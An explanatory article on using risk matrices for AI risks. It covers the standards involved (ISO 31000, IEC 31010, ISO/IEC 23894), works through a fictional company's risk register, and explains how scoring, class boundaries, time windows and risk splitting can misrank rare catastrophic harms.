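# Risk matrices for AI: scoring likelihood and consequence, and the limits for rare catastrophes

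## What a risk matrix is and where AI risk standards use it

A risk matrix is a grid for rating risks. One axis lists classes of likelihood, the other lists classes of consequence, and each cell holds a rating, usually with a colour. An assessor picks the class that fits the risk on each axis and reads the rating from the cell where the two meet. Organisations use the ratings to decide which risks to treat first, which to refer to senior management and which to leave alone. Standards writers also call the grid a consequence/likelihood matrix, and many companies call it a heat map.

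A simple risk matrix might have three columns, running from minor harm on the left to severe harm on the right, and three rows, running from rare at the bottom to frequent at the top. The three cells nearest the bottom-left corner are green, the three nearest the top-right corner are red, and the diagonal between them is amber. For a company's customer-service chatbot, frequent but minor refund errors would go in the top-left cell and a rare but severe leak of the whole customer database would go in the bottom-right cell, so both would be rated amber.

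A cell can hold more than a colour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a word such as "moderate", a score from 1 to 20, a priority category, a class letter, or an expected rate of harm in casualties or pounds per year. Colours belong only in the cells, because each one rates a combination of likelihood and consequence, not severity alone. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, warn against colouring the axes as well, a mistake they had seen in print.

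### Likelihood, consequence, ordinal scale, expected loss

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens in a stated period. IEC's *Risk management* (2019) is the catalogue of assessment techniques that the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It deliberately defines likelihood loosely, as the chance of something happening, whether people measure it or judge it, in words or in numbers. It avoids "probability" because English speakers tend to hear a mathematical term in it. The full text, also available in an identical national edition, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), has an example of why the period matters. Suppliers might fail 1% of projects within two months and 3% within six, so an assessor who writes "unlikely" without a period could mean either.

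Consequence, which many authors call severity or impact, is how bad the outcome is if the event happens. One event can end in several ways, so the chance of the event usually differs from the chance of a particular consequence. For example, the chatbot might leak something in one year out of twenty and the entire database in one year out of a thousand. According to the IEC, assessors generally use the chance of the stated consequence, and should do so for every risk they compare.

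The class numbers on the axes are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A 4 is more than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much. The Ministry of Defence notes that where the bands have numerical limits, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten. On such a scale, a consequence of 4 is about a hundred times as large as a consequence of 2.

Expected loss, which is probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is the usual quantitative measure for judging whether a matrix ranks risks properly. Say the chatbot has a 60% chance in any year of a refund mistake that costs $50,000, and a 0.1% chance of a leak that costs $30 million. Both have an expected loss of $30,000 a year, so by this measure the matrix is right to rate both amber. Someone who would much rather face the refund mistake than the leak will find this measure too crude, and the IEC standard partly supports that view.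 It cautions that a simple product hides the difference between rare severe risks and frequent small ones, and that when one risk has a range of possible outcomes, the average hides the unlikely severe ones.

The risk matrix seems to have originated in American military safety practice. A 1978 US Department of Defense instruction on occupational safety was an early step, and a 1984 military standard, MIL-STD-882B, set out a five-by-four version. Business planners were drawing similar grids at about that time. By 2015, according to Vatanpour and colleagues, the technique had spread to highway construction, finance and counter-terrorism, and the World Health Organization had adopted it for acute public health events and drinking water.

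### The chain from ISO 31000 to AI

An AI risk assessor who works from international standards meets the matrix through three documents.

ISO 31000:2018 gives guidelines for managing any type of risk in any organisation. Assessors identify what could go wrong, analyse it (how it could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be), evaluate the result against the organisation's criteria, and then treat the risks that need treatment. IEC 31010:2019, the catalogue quoted above, describes about forty techniques for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. It makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given circumstance, so a technique's inclusion is not an endorsement.

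ISO/IEC 23894:2023 applies the process to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI systems. It is meant to be used with ISO 31000:2018, according to the scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *Information technology*. European standards bodies adopted the same text in 2024, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* notes. All three documents are guidance, so a company could follow them without using a risk matrix.

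ISO is revising one of the three, ISO 31000. ISO's *Risk management* describes the third edition as a committee draft that will replace the 2018 text. Comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to *Risk management*, the entry for it from the Serbian standards body, ISS. ISO had not advanced the draft by June.

The current edition of IEC 31010 dates from 2019. Its committee will leave the contents unchanged until the stability date of 2027, after which it can reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw the standard. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed no project to revise ISO/IEC 23894, although the AI committee responsible for it was drafting separate guidance on the risks of generative AI. ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date, so it will probably refer to a superseded text for a while once the new edition of ISO 31000 is published.

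### How AI rules define risk

Lawmakers and government bodies define AI risk in ways that suit a two-axis grid. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm occurring and the severity of that harm. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

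The words "combination" and "composite" leave the method open. A matrix satisfies both definitions, as does a calculated expected loss and, arguably, a written judgement that weighs likelihood and consequence. The legal definition therefore gives a company no reason to prefer a coloured grid to a number, though the company is still expected to account for both likelihood and consequence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models relies instead on tiers of model capability.

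NIST's Playbook, a companion with suggested actions, comes closer to the matrix. It gives red-amber-green as an example of a qualitative scale for an AI system's impact, lists simulations and econometric methods as other options, and advises organisations to apply their chosen scale uniformly across all their AI systems. It also suggests multiplying impact by likelihood as one way to get an overall measure. The colours rate only impact, which is one axis of a risk matrix. A company that uses them needs to distinguish red for impact from red for risk, or it will repeat the confusion that Vatanpour and colleagues describe.

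### Where the matrix sits in IEC 31010

IEC 31010 groups the techniques in Annex B by their main use. It lists the risk matrix in B.10, recording and reporting, next to the risk register. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each could fail, is in B.2, with the techniques for identifying risk. So is its extension FMECA, which adds a ranking by criticality. Risk indices, which combine ratings of several factors into one score, are in B.8, with the techniques for evaluating how significant a risk is.

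B.5 covers techniques for understanding consequences and likelihood, and the risk matrix is not among them. It includes fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees, which work forward from a first event to its possible outcomes. It also includes Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation. With these methods, an analyst builds a likelihood from smaller parts that others can check. A matrix only displays a likelihood that the assessor has already estimated from data or judgement. If a team puts "AI-assisted attack on a power grid" in the "unlikely" row, any analysis supporting that rating must have been done beforehand, and there may have been none.

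It would be too strong to conclude that the drafters forbid using the matrix for analysis. They also graded every technique for each step of the ISO 31000 process, and the grades are kinder to the matrix than its place in the annex is:

| Technique | Place in Annex B | Identification | Consequence | Likelihood | Level of risk | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | B.10 | not applicable | applicable | applicable | strongly applicable | applicable |
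| Risk indices | B.8 | not applicable | strongly applicable | strongly applicable | applicable | strongly applicable |
| FMEA | B.2 | strongly applicable | strongly applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| FMECA | B.2 | strongly applicable | strongly applicable | strongly applicable | strongly applicable | strongly applicable |
| Fault tree | B.5 | applicable | not applicable | strongly applicable | applicable | applicable |
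| Event tree | B.5 | not applicable | strongly applicable | applicable | applicable | applicable |

Some of these grades are hard to defend. An event tree, which an analyst can use to calculate the frequency of each outcome, gets the same grade for likelihood as a matrix, and a risk index gets a better one. The grades probably reflect how people use the techniques more than what the techniques can establish. The matrix's place in B.10 is a more useful guide for a reader judging somebody else's AI risk assessment. It implies that a finished matrix is a report, so the reader should ask for the analysis behind it.

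The text that Standards Malaysia adopted describes the matrix as a common screening tool when a team has identified many risks and must decide which to refer upwards. It also allows the matrix where there is too little data for detailed analysis, or where the stakes don't justify the time. The allowance for limited data matters for new AI harms, since they usually have little data. But the same clause calls for some data to set realistic scales, and the text gives no guidance for cases where even that is missing.

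### The limitations the standard admits

The 2009 edition of IEC 31010, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, listed two strengths and five limitations of the risk matrix. The 2019 edition lists four strengths and eleven limitations. The strengths are that a matrix is relatively easy to use, ranks risks quickly, displays them clearly, and can compare risks with different types of consequence. The last strength seems to conflict with one of the limitations, that it is difficult to combine or compare levels of risk across different categories of consequence. An assessor can put a privacy breach and a physical injury on the same matrix, but whether a "serious" breach equals a "serious" injury depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the scales.

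Several of the limitations concern those scales. Designing a valid matrix takes expertise, common scales rarely suit every part of an organisation, and unambiguous wording is hard to achieve, yet the validity of every rating depends on how well this work is done. The 2009 edition also described the use of a matrix as very subjective, with significant variation between raters. The 2019 edition added, "This leaves it open to manipulation."

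Others concern how assessors describe a risk before they rate it. The matrix needs a single indicative consequence for each risk, so where many outcomes are possible, the ranking depends on which one the assessor picks. It also depends on the level of detail. Suppose an AI company lists "our model helps someone write working malware" with a 10% chance in a year. If a colleague splits the entry into ten kinds of malware, each may come out at about 1% and drop a likelihood class, which makes the register look safer although the model hasn't changed. The ten ratings can't be added back together on the grid because, as the drafters point out, nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one. They therefore want teams to settle how they group scenarios before ranking anything.

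The list of eleven limitations omits a notable argument published eleven years earlier. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, and that its ratings can be worse than random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. Vatanpour and colleagues discuss his argument at length. The drafters do cite a review of the strengths and weaknesses of risk matrices as further reading.

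Three other limitations the standard acknowledges matter most for rare catastrophic harm. First, its list notes that a properly calibrated matrix needs very low likelihood classes for many individual risks, and that people find such classes difficult to conceptualise. An assessor of an AI system may have to say whether a mass-casualty event has a chance of one in ten thousand a year or one in a hundred thousand. Second, the general part of Standards Malaysia's text says that estimating a valid magnitude "becomes impossible" where assessors can identify the source of a risk, such as a systemic problem, but can hardly specify what might follow or how likely it is. Third, the standard warns that an average loses information about unlikely severe outcomes, but states that it does not include techniques for dealing with extreme values.

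## How to build and fill in a risk matrix for AI risks

To build a risk matrix, an assessor decides and records whose losses count, over what period, which events to list, which outcome of each event to rate, where to set the boundaries between classes, whether to rate before or after safeguards, and how to colour the cells. Most of these choices can affect which colour a risk gets, even if the risk is the same.

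### The example register

A fictional company develops a large AI model and sells a customer-service chatbot, a tool that screens job applicants, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. Its risk register, or list of recorded risks, has five entries, A to E. All the figures are also fictional.

| Class | Likelihood in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
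| 1 | under 1% | under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5–20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20–50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | over 50% | over $100 million |

The company multiplies the two class numbers to get a risk score. Scores of 1 to 5 are green, 6 to 14 yellow and 15 to 25 red.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Classes | Score | Colour | Expected loss a year |
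|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot gives customers wrong advice | 90% | $200,000 | 5 × 2 | 10 | yellow | $180,000 |
| B: applicants bring a claim over biased screening | 30% | $5 million | 4 × 3 | 12 | yellow | $1.5 million |
| C: data leak through an AI agent | 15% | $40 million | 3 × 4 | 12 | yellow | $6 million |
| D: agent causes a large outage | 3% | $300 million | 2 × 5 | 10 | yellow | $9 million |
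| E: model materially helps a mass-casualty attack | 0.2% | $2 trillion | 1 × 5 | 5 | green | $4 billion |

The expected losses add up to about $4.02 billion a year. Risk E accounts for 99.6% of that, but it is the only risk rated green, because a risk in the lowest likelihood class can't score above 5 on this grid, however large the loss.

Some practitioners defend risk matrices. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that a risk in the top ten will get attention, and that it hardly matters whether it comes third or fourth. That is a reasonable argument for B and C, but it doesn't address E, which comes last.

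### Whose losses count

The company counts losses to everyone, so it puts E at $2 trillion, the value of 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. If it counted only its own losses, a company worth $5 billion couldn't lose much more than that before going bankrupt. E's expected loss would then fall from $4 billion to $10 million a year, about the same as D's, but its score would still be 5.

IEC 31010 allows either count because it ties the consequence scale to the organisation's own objectives. Public bodies tend to count harm to others. EU institutions that follow the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) rate harm to the people whose data they process. Australian officials use the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which covers harm to individuals, communities,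 the environment and the collective rights of cultural groups. A company with a risk like E would find the narrow count hard to defend, since nearly all of the loss would fall on people who have no dealings with it.

Counting harm to outsiders also means comparing different kinds of harm. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts a single matrix for injuries, environmental damage and money if assessors can express them all in common units. The example register uses dollars, which required putting a price on a death. A scale defined in words avoids an explicit price. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* describes each consequence class separately for each kind of harm. For example, it describes a "minor" loss of access to a public service as limited and reversible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used one severity scale for physical,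 financial, psychological and societal harm.

### The time window

Talbot lists the missing time frame among the limitations of matrices. Here are the scores that the example register would show over one month, one year and ten years, if each risk's yearly chance stayed constant and one year had no influence on the next:

| Risk | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, yellow | 10, yellow | 10, yellow |
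| B | 6, yellow | 12, yellow | 15, red |
| C | 8, yellow | 12, yellow | 20, red |
| D | 5, green | 10, yellow | 20, red |
| E | 5, green | 5, green | 10, yellow |

Over ten years, the chance of D grows from 3% to about 26%, which moves it from yellow to one of the two highest risks on the list. E reaches 2% and turns yellow. A short window suits AI in one way, because products change every few months and the yearly chance may not stay constant. But it also puts rare harms in the bottom class. The company can pick any window as long as it states its choice and uses the same window for every entry.

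A percentage is also ambiguous unless its population is stated. IEC 31010 gives the example of a "5%" chance of supplier failure, which could mean 5% of projects or 5% of suppliers. With AI products, a developer and its customers can rate the same kind of incident very differently. Suppose 40 customers run the company's agents and each has a 0.4% chance a year of a $40 million leak. A customer rating its own risk would put it in likelihood class 1. The developer has about a 15% chance of at least one such leak a year across all 40 customers, which is risk C in class 3.

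### The event and its outcome

"Data leak" and "misuse" are too broad to rate consistently, because two people will picture different things. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI Kaplan and Garrick's older definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Talbot's checklist for writing the scenario covers the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. For C, the scenario might be: "An outsider hides instructions in an email, the agent follows them and sends out customer records, and the company and its customers lose $40 million." A different source, such as a careless employee, would need a different safeguard and probably have a different likelihood.

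A safeguard's failure shouldn't get its own entry, because IEC 31010 advises against rating it as an independent risk. The chance that the email filter fails, for example, should be included in C's likelihood.

Even a well-written event can end in several ways. Talbot recommends rating the worst credible outcome, which is milder than the worst imaginable one. Someone who slips on a wet kitchen floor could die, but bruises are far more likely, and an organisation that cares about both can list minor injury, major injury and death as separate risks. Suppose the company did that for C:

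- a $300,000 leak with a 60% chance scores 5 × 2 = 10
- the $40 million leak in the register, with a 15% chance, scores 3 × 4 = 12
- a $1 billion leak with a 0.5% chance scores 1 × 5 = 5

All three scores are legitimate, but pairing the 60% chance of a small leak with the consequences of the biggest one is a mistake. It gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest score on the grid.

The word "credible" gives a team a lot of discretion over rare harms. A team that takes it to mean "has happened somewhere before" would leave E out of the register. A team that rated the most likely outcome might record a failed attack with few or no deaths. When a risk's outcomes span several consequence classes, a separate entry for each class is safer than a single compromise rating.

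### Class boundaries

No method is established for choosing the classes. Many practitioners use the ranges in their company's best-practice documents, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil-industry magazine JPT of a conference paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. The most common size is five rows by five columns. Most matrices are square, though there is no technical reason for them to be.

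IEC 31010 recommends a consequence scale that runs from the largest credible loss down to the smallest one of interest. Each class on both axes should generally be about ten times the one below. The standard also recommends testing a draft matrix to see whether the actions it leads to match the organisation's attitude to risk. The example register follows the tenfold rule for consequences but not for likelihood, where the boundaries are 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Its top consequence class has no upper limit, so D and E share it although E's loss is more than 6,000 times as large. JPT describes a similar grid, in which a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one (about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout) fall in the same class.

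The drafters have another test, which is especially useful for catastrophic AI risks. If an organisation would tolerate its worst consequence at some low likelihood, the bottom likelihood class should represent that tolerable level. They add that several risks may lead to the same consequence, so the tolerable level for any one of them must be lower still. In the example register, the bottom class runs up to 1% a year. To pass the test, the company would have to tolerate a 0.9% yearly chance (about one in 110) of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. It presumably wouldn't, so the matrix fails.

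AI test results rarely come sorted into consequence classes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers run on their models. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those have a principled justification for them. Many of the others sort a model's answers into harmful and harmless. The assessor therefore has to set the consequence classes from other evidence, such as past claims or the cost of comparable incidents.

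### Before or after controls

Assessors often rate a risk before and after applying controls (the safeguards that reduce it), and call the results inherent and residual risk. They don't agree on what inherent means. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines it as the risk with standard controls already in place and no new ones. IEC 31010's drafters report another usage, in which practitioners assume that every control that can fail does fail. Suppose the company's email filter keeps the chance of C at 15%, and that without the filter it would be 60%. C's inherent score would be 3 × 4 = 12 (yellow) under the agency's definition and 5 × 4 = 20 (red) under the other usage.

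The drafters acknowledge that the terms are hard to define and advise assessors to state what they assume about controls. In the example register, the assumption is that existing controls are in place and sometimes fail. Such assumptions are easy to leave vague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to rate severity "with pragmatic mitigations in place" and deliberately kept the description brief, so two experts may have had different safeguards in mind.

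Rating a risk again after adding a control is a poor way to measure what the control achieves. If a better filter cuts the likelihood of C from 15% to 6%, the expected loss falls by $3.6 million a year, but the score stays at 12. If D's likelihood were 1.1% and a small fix cut it to 0.9%, the expected loss would fall by only $600,000 a year, but D would turn from yellow to green. A manager with a target for reducing the number of yellow risks would choose the small fix.

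The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires Australian agencies to start an assessment at the design stage and finalise it before deployment. A residual rating at the design stage is a forecast about controls that haven't been built yet, so the agency needs to check it again once they exist. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to implement the assessments for in-scope uses by 15 December 2026.

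### The colour rule

Colours usually come with instructions. In the scheme that JPT describes, green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable without mitigation. The person who colours the grid therefore decides which risks the organisation will accept. The corners where one class is at its lowest and the other at its highest show how much official matrices differ:

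| Matrix | Lowest likelihood, worst consequence | Highest likelihood, mildest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Very high | Medium |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Medium | Medium |
| NZTA | 5 out of 25 | 5 out of 25 |
| Example register | 5, green | 5, green |

The Australian ratings come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, and the New Zealand ratings come from *Risk matrix*, an example published by the country's transport agency, NZTA. E would be "very high" on the European grid, where every risk in the top severity column gets that rating. On the Australian grid it would be "medium", so an agency could not stop after the initial screening and would have to do a full assessment, change the project or drop it.

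A company that wants to give severe outcomes extra weight can colour the cells directly, as the EDPS grid does and IEC 31010 allows. Multiplying likelihood by consequence can't add this weight because it treats the two ratings alike, and multiplying ranks is mathematically doubtful. Some developers multiply by a third rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an extract from a provider's framework that also rates how observable a hazard is, giving a score between 1 and 64.

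### The record

Under IEC 31010, assessors should document their methods, the reasons for their assumptions, the limits of their data and how confident they are in the results. For a matrix, the most useful thing to record is the estimate behind each class. Someone who inherits only "E: 1 × 5, green" can't tell whether the team meant 0.9% or 0.0001%, and can't re-rate the risk if the company changes its classes. They can do both if the record includes "0.2% a year, $2 trillion, all victims counted, current safeguards". The team should also write down its estimates before looking up the colours, because the Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny.

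The team should also record its uncertainty, which the Ministry of Defence suggests showing by plotting a risk with error bars instead of a single point. Suppose the company thinks E's likelihood could be from 0.02% to 2%. Its expected loss then ranges from $400 million to $40 billion a year, and its error bar crosses from green into yellow. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. Under that rule, E scores 10 and turns yellow, but only if the team acknowledges the upper end of its range.

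### Accident splitting

Splitting D into narrower entries lowers its rating, as it did for the malware entry that a colleague split into ten. Suppose an engineer replaces D with four entries, one for each cause: a faulty update, a misread instruction, a hijacked agent, and two agents working against each other. Each has a 0.75% chance of causing the $300 million outage, so each scores 1 × 5 = 5.

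| Version of the register | Entries | Likelihood of each | Score of each | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D as one risk | 1 | 3% | 10, yellow | $9 million |
| D split by cause | 4 | 0.75% | 5, green | $9 million |

The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". It can happen without bad intent, because each cause has its own fix and engineers naturally list causes separately. The Ministry also says there is no single correct level of detail.

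E may already be the result of splitting. If its 0.2% covers only one route to a mass-casualty attack and the model offers six routes with the same chance, the combined likelihood is about 1.2%, which puts E in class 2 with a score of 10 and turns it yellow. One workable rule is to make a single entry for each outcome and list the causes underneath. A team that prefers separate entries can also rate the group as a whole and act on the group's colour if it is worse.

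### Why ratings do not add up

Adding the scores of the pieces does not correct for splitting a risk. The four green entries for D add up to 20, which is in the red band, although the same outage scored 10 as a single entry. The total for the whole register is also misleading. The five scores add up to 49, and eliminating E would cut that total by a tenth but the expected loss by 99.6%.

The scores are ranks, so their sum has no unit. Counting colours also fails, because a green cell can hold a risk that costs a few hundred dollars a year or, as with E, $4 billion. The Ministry of Defence points out that a matrix presents issues one at a time and doesn't help anyone understand total exposure. It also warns that two systems rated on the same matrix may not be comparable, because they can differ in how many people they expose and how many kinds of accident they can have.

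The Digital Transformation Agency avoids summing by using a project's highest single rating as its overall rating. This is reasonable, but a project with one medium risk gets the same rating as a project with fifty. The example register would be yellow overall with or without E.

Expected losses in the same unit can be added even when the risks are connected, but the chance of a very bad year depends on how they are connected. C and D both involve the company's agents. If they are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.45%. If every outage starts with a hijacked agent that also leaks data, the chance is 3%, and a combined loss of $340 million is almost seven times as likely. IEC 31010 warns that totals can be grossly misleading if they ignore such links, and it suggests Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of possible years at random and adds up the losses in each.

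## Risk scores, risk indices and risk priority numbers

Most teams get a risk score by multiplying the two class numbers. They could also add them, and the choice can change which risk ranks first. Suppose one risk is in likelihood class 1 and consequence class 5, and a more frequent but milder one is in likelihood class 2 and consequence class 3. The rare, severe risk ranks first if the team adds the numbers (6 to 5) but second if it multiplies them (5 to 6).

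### Why the arithmetic has no fixed meaning

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, traces the difficulty to the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished. Ordinal numbers, like the class numbers on a matrix, give only an order. Differences are meaningful on an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, but ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability. Multiplying a 15% annual chance by a $40 million loss gives an expected loss of $6 million a year, while multiplying likelihood class 3 by consequence class 4 gives 12, which has no unit. The second multiplication looks plausible because the classes are written as digits, but Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity".

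Any set of rising numbers keeps the classes in order and so labels them equally well. Krisper's list of numberings includes scales that start at 0 and scales that double at each step. They have these effects on the example register:

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 1 to 5, multiplied | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Classes 1 to 5, added | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Classes 0 to 4, multiplied | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
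| Classes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, multiplied | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 16 |

Numbering the levels from 0 gives E a score of zero, as if helping a mass-casualty attack carried no risk. Krisper warns that a zero on one axis makes the whole score zero, whatever the value on the other. With doubling numbers, multiplication gives the same ranking as addition, and the company can no longer distinguish B and C from A and D, a distinction that came only from the numbering.

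One risk outranks another under every possible numbering of the classes only if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on one. Among the ten pairs in the register, only D and E meet that test, since they share the top consequence class and D is more likely. Choosing different numbers that still increase from class to class could reverse the order of any of the other nine pairs. D outranks E under every numbering, but E has the higher expected loss.

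Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard's severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, then add the ratings instead of multiplying them. Sums from 7 to 10 correspond to four safety levels, A to D, and lower sums need only ordinary quality management. Multiplying would make the levels overlap, since a product of 12 could belong to level A (ratings of 3, 2 and 2) or level B (1, 4 and 3). Krisper says that a drop from level D to level C halves the development effort, so changing one rating by a single class can make a large difference in cost. Adding is easier to defend when each class is a fixed multiple of the one below, because adding the ratings then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Krisper says this is roughly true of these scales.

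### Thirty papers that recommend matrices

The most detailed test of risk scores comes from the oil and gas industry. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2013 conference paper published in a journal in 2014, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how engineers who recommend matrices use them. They searched an industry database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. From those 407, they kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as a best practice and showed one in use, then removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30.

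This selection fairly represents what advocates of matrices publish in one industry. It is much weaker evidence about matrices in other industries, or about companies that use them but don't publish papers.

Five of the 30 papers, or about 17%, numbered their classes downwards, so that 1 was the worst. Nearly all the rest numbered them upwards (the appendix lists no system for one). To find out whether this matters, Thomas and colleagues took a published drilling example with three possible outcomes of losing fluid in a well. They scored the outcomes on a six-by-six grid, first with 6 as the worst class and then with 1 as the worst:

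| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Score, 6 worst | Rank | Score, 1 worst | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 12 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The blowout moves from last to first, although the information about the well hasn't changed. Thomas and colleagues ask how an engineer would defend such a plan in court. For their later tests they assume losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, which give expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The common upward numbering therefore ranks the three outcomes in reverse order of expected loss.

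They also varied the class boundaries. They kept the lowest class on each axis fixed and made each later boundary a constant multiple of the one before, then changed that multiple. With 6 as the worst class, loss of well control ranked first at a likelihood multiple of 2.15, last at 2.20 and second at 2.25. It fell to last because a boundary moved from 9.9% to 10.6%, past its 10% chance, and rose to second because another moved from 4.8% to 5.1%, past the blowout's 5% chance. Changing the consequence boundaries also changed the ranking when 1 was the worst class, but not when 6 was.

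### The same tests on the example register

Here is the register with the classes renumbered so that 1 is the worst, and then with the original numbering but the $10 million boundary moved to $50 million:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 | B and C, then A and D, then E |
| 1 is the worst class | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A and D, then E, then B and C |
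| $10 million boundary moved to $50 million | 10 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 5 | B, then A and D, then C, then E |

Renumbering turns class L into 6 − L and class C into 6 − C, so the new product is 36 − 6(L + C) + LC. Risks A to D all have classes that add up to 7, so their new score is the old one minus 6. Low scores now mean high risk, so the order of the four risks reverses in the middle row. In general, multiplying upward numbers ranks risks in the middle of both scales higher, while multiplying downward numbers ranks lopsided ones such as D higher. Adding the numbers keeps the order the same after renumbering, because every sum becomes 12 minus the old sum.

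The test is therefore a strong objection to multiplied scores, but a weaker one to a grid whose owner coloured each cell directly without doing any arithmetic.

Moving the boundary drops C from joint first to fourth. The $40 million leak now falls into the same class as the $5 million discrimination claim. The change is large, and a careful designer wouldn't choose it, since class 3 would then run from $1 million to $50 million and class 4 only from $50 million to $100 million. But class widths in published grids are not much more consistent. In the papers that Thomas and colleagues surveyed, the third likelihood class covered anywhere from 0.9% to 18% of the scale.

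### The lie factor

Thomas and colleagues also measured how much a score understates the differences between risks. They adapted the "lie factor" that Edward Tufte uses for misleading charts, and divided the relative change in the real quantity by the relative change in the score.

In the drilling grid, consequence class 3 runs from $250,000 to $1 million and class 4 from $1 million to $5 million. The midpoints are $625,000 and $3 million, so the loss grows by a factor of 3.8 relative to where it started:

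(3,000,000 − 625,000) ÷ 625,000 = 3.8

The score rises from 3 to 4, a relative increase of one third. The relative increase in loss is 3.8, which is 11.4 times as large, so the lie factor is 11.4. In the example register, the same step raises the midpoint loss from $5.5 million to $55 million, and the lie factor is 27.

Thomas and colleagues report average factors for nine papers, and each paper's average exceeds 1 on at least one axis. The highest is 5,935, for a likelihood scale. These averages need some care because they also write that none of the 30 papers gave enough numbers for the calculation, presumably because every top consequence class was open-ended and Thomas and colleagues had to assume a limit. *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Oil IT Journal's trade report of a talk by Bratvold, extends the finding to some 1,300 papers, which the published version doesn't support.

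A large lie factor doesn't prove that a scale is badly designed, either. The register's consequence scale follows IEC 31010's tenfold rule, but its lie factor still rises from 10 to 18 to 27 over the first three steps, because the class numbers rise by one at each step while the losses rise tenfold. Thomas and colleagues accept that logarithmic charts also compress values, but reply that those charts at least treat all the data the same way.

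On the register's likelihood scale, the factor from one level to the next stays between about 4.6 and 6.3. One step up in consequence therefore stands for a much larger change than one step up in likelihood, yet the score weights them equally. Krisper criticizes methods that combine a linear scale with a logarithmic one for the same reason.

### Does anyone know whether matrices help?

Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve risk-management decisions. They think the burden of proof lies with the people who recommend matrices, and that critics needn't offer a replacement, just as doctors didn't need a new treatment to argue against bloodletting.

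The practical effect of matrices, good or bad, is mostly unmeasured, so the lack of studies is not evidence that they make decisions worse. Thomas and colleagues concede that any method that gets people to discuss risks may be better than nothing, though they call even this debatable. Talbot, who defends matrices, replies that there is little research on their benefits, such as starting a discussion, and that he could find no evidence linking their use to an organisation's long-term survival.

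He agrees with the critics about scores, however, and writes that using a matrix to multiply likelihood by consequence "sets them up to fail". A company could follow his advice and still keep its matrix by colouring the cells and deleting the numbers.

### Risk priority numbers

In FMECA, the part-by-part failure analysis, engineers often rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how likely it is to slip past the checks, with 10 the hardest to catch). The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, and teams typically work on the failures with the highest numbers first.

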